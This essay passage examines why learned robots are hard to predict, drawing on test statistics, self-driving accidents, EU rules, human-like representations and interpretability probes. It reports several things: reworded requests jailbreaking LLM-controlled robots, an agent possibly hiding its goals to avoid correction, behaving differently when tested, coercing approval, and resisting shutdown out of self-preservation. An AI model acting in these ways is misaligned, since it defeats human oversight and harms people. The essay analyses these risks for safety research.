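Engineers can now make learned policies more legible without retraining them. Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, trained a network on 200 simulated demonstrations, froze it, and added small networks trained on the most legible fifth and the most efficient fifth of those demonstrations. The robot exaggerates its path only when another possible goal lies near its route. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) has a similar aim. Both measure legibility with formulas, such as how far the hand stays from the wrong object, which can't show that a person would guess the goal sooner. A legible reach also reveals only which object the robot will take, so the observer still has to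 guess what the robot will do with it.

### What a clean test record shows

If people can't reliably guess what a robot will do, they can test it. Suppose that it fails each trial independently with probability p. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95 percent confidence, is the one at which this chance is 5 percent:

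(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. At that rate, a robot that does 50 household tasks a day would fail every other day on average, so dangerous failures have to be far rarer. Showing with the same confidence that their rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or nearly six years of testing at one trial a minute.

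The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the robot will face. Suppose the robot always fails when a glass door is half open, and this happens in one test in a thousand. There is a 74 percent chance that 300 random trials won't include a half-open glass door. In a home where the door is half open for every tenth task, the robot will fail 10 percent of the time, even if it passed all 300 trials.

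Testers make a robot's tests resemble its future work, but they have to judge which situations are similar. We give people driving licences after watching them drive for less than an hour. This works tolerably well because people judge similarity in much the same way, so a learner who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will stop for one in a blue coat. A machine may group situations differently. The artificial agents trained in virtual copies of the chicks' chambers would have passed any test that kept the object in front of its usual background, and an examiner who thought only the object mattered would have had no reason to change the background.

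Sheidlower and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they wanted to tell participants how a robot had done on a similar task. They tried automatic measures of similarity, but the most consistent method was having three lab members judge which tasks required similar skills. Agreement among three people doesn't show that the robot's successes and failures follow the same pattern. Nineteen participants said the usefulness of past results depended on how similar the tasks were, and one would have ignored results from tasks that weren't similar enough and relied on gut feeling.

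Differences in wording can matter as much as differences in scenery. In 2024 Alexander Robey and colleagues asked three robot systems controlled by language models, including a robot dog, to perform harmful actions. The robots generally refused direct requests, but all three systems complied when the requests were automatically reworded. A person would recognise the reworded request as the same one, so testing only direct requests would have seemed sufficient.

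### What a body adds

Someone can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but a robot's mistake may do harm before anyone has seen it. A robot arm moving at 1 metre per second travels a metre in the second it takes someone to notice a problem and reach for the stop button. Legible motion helps partly by giving people an earlier warning. A body may also make people less watchful, since *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which users trusted embodied agents more.

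The best-documented accidents involve self-driving cars. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The software also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. The board mainly blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. But a person watching the road would have braked without first identifying the object.

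In October 2023 a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. According to an investigation that Cruise commissioned, the software had misclassified the accident as a side collision. Pulling over is usually safe after a minor collision, so a tester could have approved the behaviour many times. The taxi had not learned to drive by reward alone, so the accident is better evidence of the harm an unfamiliar kind of error can do than of how often a machine that learned by acting would make one.

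Continued learning makes earlier test results less reliable. The 300 trials are evidence about one fixed policy, and the policy changes whenever the robot learns. An agent that never stopped learning, as Sutton proposes, would always be running a slightly different policy from the one tested. At a minute each, the trials take five hours, while the cable robot changed its behaviour substantially in 15 minutes of practice. Learning usually makes a robot better at its job, but an average improvement can hide a new failure in a rare situation.

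### Rules for machines that change

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable from 20 January 2027, covers machines with what it calls "self-evolving behaviour". Before putting such a machine on the market, manufacturers must assess the hazards they can foresee arising as it evolves in the ways they intend. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and space for movement, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety-related decisions and keep it for a year.

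If a machine's self-evolving part uses machine learning to perform a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping an arm, an independent body has to assess it before sale. A robot that learns to grip cups but relies on a separate, fixed system to stop near people doesn't need this assessment merely because it learns.

Limits on movement are the most useful of these rules for a machine whose thinking is hard to anticipate, because engineers can enforce them without knowing why the machine moves. But they do little to stop a robot that stays in the kitchen from putting the wrong thing in the oven. The duty to foresee hazards is harder to meet. A manufacturer can list the skills it expects a robot to acquire, but it may not anticipate the methods the robot will use, just as the designers who rewarded a boat for hitting targets did not.

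### Horses and calculators

People have long relied on animals and machines they don't understand. Few riders know how a horse's brain works, and horses shy at plastic bags, which no person would do. Anthis and colleagues point out that people readily use calculators, even though calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else. They argue that people need a clear picture of what a tool can and can't do, and that resemblance to humans is only one way to get it. People can also get it from long experience with the tool, or from failures that follow an obvious pattern.

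This is a good reply when the machine stays the same and its failures are easy to notice. A calculator does one kind of job and gives the same answer every time. What riders learn about one horse applies to most others, because horses share an evolved nature that changes slowly. Nothing guarantees that learned agents will be similar in this way, and Pak and colleagues' artificial agents differed widely. Experience with one trained robot may therefore be little help in predicting how the next version will behave.

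Copies of the same policy are more alike than any two horses, however, and a company can pool their experience. Ten thousand robots that each did 300 tasks a day would complete the 3 million trials in one day, in real homes. This is an advantage over animals, but the company gets the evidence by exposing its customers to the risk, and it has to start again after each substantial update. An unusual situation that confuses one robot will also confuse every identical copy. The record would be even weaker evidence if a capable system, unlike a horse, could tell when people were testing it and behaved differently then.

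When people lack experience with a machine, they can limit what it is able to do. Factories have fenced off powerful robots for decades, so the workers outside don't need to know how the controller works. A robot that helps a family make dinner can't work behind a fence. Its makers can restrict its speed and strength, which prevents many injuries, but a slow, weak robot could still hurt someone by mixing up two bottles of medicine.

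## Would a more human-like machine be safer?

People mostly mix up medicine bottles that look alike, so families know to keep similar ones apart. If a robot confused bottles only when a person would, the same precaution would work. A machine with human-like concepts might also need fewer examples to learn what people value, and one with human-like motives might care about the people around it. These benefits depend on different kinds of resemblance, and a machine could have one kind without the others.

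| What the machine shares with people | Possible benefit | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts: which things it treats as alike | It learns values from fewer examples, and people can foresee more of its mistakes | It knows what people want but doesn't care |
| Reasoning: how it gets from what it knows to a plan | People can follow its plans and guess its next step | It plans a theft as intelligibly as a human thief would |
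| Motives: what it pursues | It treats people well even when nobody is checking | It has human ambition or spite as well as human kindness |

### Learning values from a few examples

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, treat teaching as sending messages. A teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as whether it is more like a cat than a car. If the student disagrees with the teacher about a proportion ε of such comparisons, each answer gives the student only

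C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. When ε is 0.1, C is 0.53, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers as one who always agrees. When ε is 0.5, C is 0 and no number of answers is enough. But when ε is 0.9, C is 0.53 again, because a student who nearly always disagrees can simply reverse each answer. The theory therefore predicts that learners with middling alignment do worst.

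Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image-recognition networks with more than 425,000 human judgements of similarity, then had the networks learn new categories from 1 to 80 pictures each. The most human-like networks learned best, and the least human-like did better than those in the middle. The pattern was the same for photographs that most networks misclassify but people do not. On one measure of alignment with humans, the five most human-like networks got 60 percent of these photographs right, the five nearest the average got 10 percent, and the five least human-like got 31 percent.

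The theory may not explain the success of the least human-like networks. Reversing the answers works only for a student who disagrees more than half the time, but the researchers measured how far each network was from the average network, not from that halfway point. One family of networks combined very low alignment with good learning, so its design may account for part of the pattern. The study also compared different networks rather than following one network as it became more human-like. Still, the study's results are a reason not to assume that every step towards human-likeness helps.

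To find out whether human-like concepts help with values, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, wrote 50 descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office", and had people rate how moral each one was. A simple agent repeatedly chose from ten of the actions and received roughly the rating of its choice as a reward. Each agent also had a fixed table of how similar the actions were to one another, taken from one of 20 language models. It estimated the rating of an untried action from the ratings y of actions it had tried:

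estimate = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …

The weights w come from the table. Suppose an agent has learned that stealing sweets has a rating of 10 and returning a wallet has a rating of 90. If stealing a bicycle is much closer to stealing sweets than to returning a wallet in its table, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the agent estimates a rating of 18 for stealing the bicycle. A table that grouped the bicycle with the wallet, perhaps because people leave both in the street, would reverse the weights and raise the estimate to 82.

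The agents practised on 25 of the actions for 1,000 steps, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. Agents whose tables were closer to human judgements of similarity chose better among the new actions. This closeness had a correlation of 0.63 with the average moral rating of their choices and −0.69 with the number of bad choices. The benefit also appeared for most of the other values tested, including fairness and honesty.

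The results during practice were less reassuring, although the researchers conclude that alignment makes learning safer. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, agents with more human-like tables made slightly more bad choices while they learned, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.22. When the researchers measured alignment on the practice actions alone, three of these four correlations became slightly negative. The experiment is good evidence that human-like concepts help an agent apply values to new cases, but weak evidence that they prevent harm while it learns, which would also matter for a robot learning in someone's home.

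Human-like concepts make values easier to learn, but they don't make an agent adopt them. These agents preferred good actions only because their reward was people's ratings. If the designers had rewarded them with 100 minus the rating, the same table would have helped them find the worst new actions just as efficiently.

### Making mistakes more human

Image networks often group things in ways that people find odd. One common network represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, which can share their colours, textures or backgrounds. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this with a task in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures. They adjusted one network, the teacher, to match people's choices and how uncertain those choices were. They then used the teacher to generate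 answers for many new sets of pictures, and trained other networks to match those answers. *Nature* published the work in 2025.

The team tested the networks on new judgements from 473 people. When the pictures came from broadly different categories, the untrained networks agreed with the most common human answer 36 to 57 percent of the time (guessing would have given 33 percent). After the training, they agreed 66 to 69 percent of the time, more often than individual people agreed with the majority of the others (62 percent).

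The networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. Its correlation with how long people took to answer about these pictures rose from at most 0.18 before the training to about 0.5 afterwards. This could be useful in a robot, because people would be more likely to be watching when it was unsure. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that fool networks but not people. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025), the training took several orders of magnitude less computing than training the networks from scratch.

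None of the systems in these experiments has a body. The networks sort photographs, and Wynn and colleagues' agents choose sentences from a list. A robot with the same concepts might classify a wine glass as more like a mug than a hammer and still grip the glass too hard. Human judgements also contain prejudices, which a network can learn, so Muttenthaler and colleagues say that perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable.

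### Copying more of the brain

Mineault and colleagues want to borrow much more from people than their judgements of similarity. They look to humans because humans are the only agents known to have general intelligence, and because they cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore fairly safely and understand what others mean. They propose copying whatever makes animal senses robust, training AI on brain recordings, working out the brain's reward function, and simulating whole brains in virtual bodies. They also want to use neuroscience methods to check what AI systems are doing.

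Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that humans are an odd model for safety, since people wage war and favour their own groups. They propose copying selected traits, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate, and leaving out the rest. This seems feasible for perception but may be much harder for cooperation, because people cooperate partly out of loyalty to a group, and the same loyalty helps them fight other groups. Many of the proposals are also still at an early stage, as Mineault and colleagues say.

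Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues for a more natural AI on different grounds. A robot waiter, for example, has to deal with situations nobody planned for, so it needs to set its own subgoals, imagine alternatives and keep learning. The same abilities would let it deceive and disobey. Minai concludes that a useful general agent can never be perfectly safe. The realistic aim, in Minai's view, is "bounded alignment", in which almost everyone affected finds the agent's behaviour acceptable almost all the time, the most we expect of well-behaved people and trained animals.

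Minai would make machines more like animals in their architecture and drives, so that people and machines could understand each other. Developers would also teach values in stages from the beginning, as parents do. The current practice is to train a model on enormous amounts of data and correct its behaviour afterwards, which Minai compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves.

A machine with familiar drives would probably be easier to understand, as Minai argues, but that would not be enough to make it safe. We understand the motives of a tiger stalking its prey, one of Minai's own examples, but the tiger is still dangerous. Minai treats self-preservation as a basic drive of any general intelligence and says it gives rise to others, such as dominance-seeking. A machine with these drives would have a familiar reason to resist being switched off.

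Behaving acceptably "almost always" is also less reassuring when there are many machines. If a fleet of robots did 3 million tasks a day and behaved acceptably in 99.99 percent of them, it would still behave unacceptably 300 times a day.

### A capable machine that doesn't care

Byrnes thinks a machine that learned the way the brain does, but without the brain's social drives, would be something like a very capable sociopath. Giving it a body would not make it care about others. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he says that developers could easily add a virtual or robotic body if intelligence turned out to need one, but they would still have to choose the rewards.

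Byrnes also disagrees with the idea behind Minai's staged upbringing. An agent that never stops learning will eventually leave the surroundings where it grew up. Byrnes expects it to settle into whatever works in the real world given its innate drives, just as grown children who move to a distant city often drop their parents' habits. Minai hopes early training would instill values so deeply that the agent would find violating them intolerable. Neither offers an experiment that settles this. One could test it by raising identical agents in different surroundings, moving them to the same new place with the same rewards, and seeing whether the differences last.

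Silver and Sutton have suggested how an agent that learns from experience could serve people's goals. If someone wanted to get fitter, a network would build the agent's reward from measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust it using the person's feedback. Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the agent could earn this reward by forcing the person to exercise, or by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker. Silver had argued that signs of human distress would correct such behaviour. But if approval is part of the reward, the agent can also earn the reward by coercing people into approving.

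Developers fix problems like these today by changing the reward and training again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent is good enough at planning to foresee the correction and prevent it, perhaps by hiding its goals. He is "all-but-certain" that a powerful agent of this kind that seemed nice would be pretending, unless someone invents better techniques. The evidence doesn't support that much confidence, because nobody has built such an agent. But anyone designing one should explain what would make it care about people, and Silver and Sutton's outline doesn't.

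Learning more about people would not solve this problem, because an agent can understand a norm without being moved by it, as Byrnes's sociopath understands honour. An agent that sees a man queue for ice cream learns a way to get some, but gains no reason to respect queues. Most people who see the queue also feel some pull to follow the norm of queuing.

How far we can trust a system's kindness therefore depends on how it learned. Byrnes estimates that more than 95 percent of people have social drives that make them care about others, so kindness in a person is usually genuine. He also treated kindness in the language models of 2025 as some evidence of good intentions, because most of their behaviour came from imitating people. That evidence weakens as companies rely more on reward, the trend that worries Christiano. Neither reason to trust kindness would apply to an agent that had learned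 from reward alone.

A human appearance can make people forget this difference. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, a name and a human-like manner led more people to rely too much on an AI, and parents were more forgiving of a chatbot whose misunderstandings seemed human. So although human-like mistakes may be easier to predict, people may also excuse them more readily. Studies cited by Fung and colleagues suggest that a body may increase trust further.

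Giving a machine human social drives would address Byrnes's objection directly, but nobody knows how the brain's reward function produces compassion, though Byrnes is trying to find out. In the comments on *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he wrote that giving AI human-like social and moral instincts might be the "least-bad plausible plan". Developers might even be able to turn down the drive for status, which nobody can do in a child. A critic replied that we can entrust the future to the next generation only because its mistakes have been reversible, and a powerful AI's might not be. Byrnes agreed that relying on one such system would be dangerous, but doubted that we could avoid it.

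History also suggests that human social drives would not be enough to make a machine safe. Byrnes uses the European conquest of the Americas to show what a stronger group may do when it gains from killing or enslaving a weaker one. Most of those Europeans presumably had ordinary compassion, but they did not extend it to the people they conquered. A machine with human social drives might likewise care deeply about other machines but very little about people.

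### Reading an unfamiliar mind

Engineers could instead leave a machine's thinking unfamiliar and learn to interpret it. In 2025, Häon and colleagues noted in *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* that few researchers had tried this with robots. Vision-language-action models are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Several teams have since studied what happens inside these networks, and some have altered it.

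One common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that looks for a particular piece of information in a network's internal activity. If h is the activity, written as a list of numbers, the probe learns weights w and a constant b so that the sign of

score = w·h + b

separates two cases, such as fast and slow movement. Suppose h is (2, 1), w is (1, −1) and b is 0. The score is 2 − 1 = 1, which we can take to mean "fast". An engineer can then steer the network by subtracting w from its activity, which gives (1, 2) and a score of −1, or "slow". If the arm does slow down, this pattern of activity helps to control its speed and doesn't merely accompany it.

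Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites the activity as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set, in the hope that each pattern has a clear meaning. According to *RoboIRS* (2026), one team used sparse autoencoders to find patterns linked to particular actions and could then change a robot's actions without retraining it. Another team separated movement patterns the robot could reuse in new tasks from patterns that only recorded particular training episodes, and confirmed some of these patterns by steering the robot. This distinction could help with safety, because a robot that relies on memorised episodes is likely to fail when the kitchen changes.

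Steering in familiar conditions is an easier test than steering in new ones. Researchers tested one method, COAST, on partly trained robot policies and on tasks like those in the original benchmark. *RoboIRS* addresses the harder problem of restoring the performance of fully trained policies when a task changes in ways new to them. Even if this works, it would show only that engineers can improve a robot's performance by changing its internal activity, not that they have found everything that could make it dangerous.

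Knowing what a robot has recognised is also not enough to predict what it will do. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes succeeded more than 99 percent of the time in recovering how a policy linked its instruction to the scene. The fault was later in the network, in the part that produces actions. Some of the agents raised in the chicks' virtual chambers also failed to use information that their vision networks contained.

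Even an accurate probe could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a robot's plans is dangerous, and a probe classifies both safe and dangerous plans correctly 99 percent of the time. It will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one, and the robot's owner will soon start ignoring its alarms.

Byrnes supports this kind of research but doubts that it would be enough to make a brain-like system safe. Some of what the system knows may be impossible to put into words, like the habits of a charismatic salesperson. There may be millions of patterns to examine, and they will keep changing as the system learns. A company that paused its system to check them could lose business to a less careful rival. The changing patterns are already a practical problem, because a probe trained before the cable robot's short practice might be unreliable afterwards.

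Someone also has to decide what a probe should look for. When a machine uses a concept that people lack, researchers may first have to learn it from the machine, as grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's. Dangerous motives are a familiar concept, but they are harder to detect. To train a probe to detect an intention to harm people, engineers need examples of internal activity with and without that intention. If a machine had successfully hidden such an intention, they would have no examples from it that they could label correctly.
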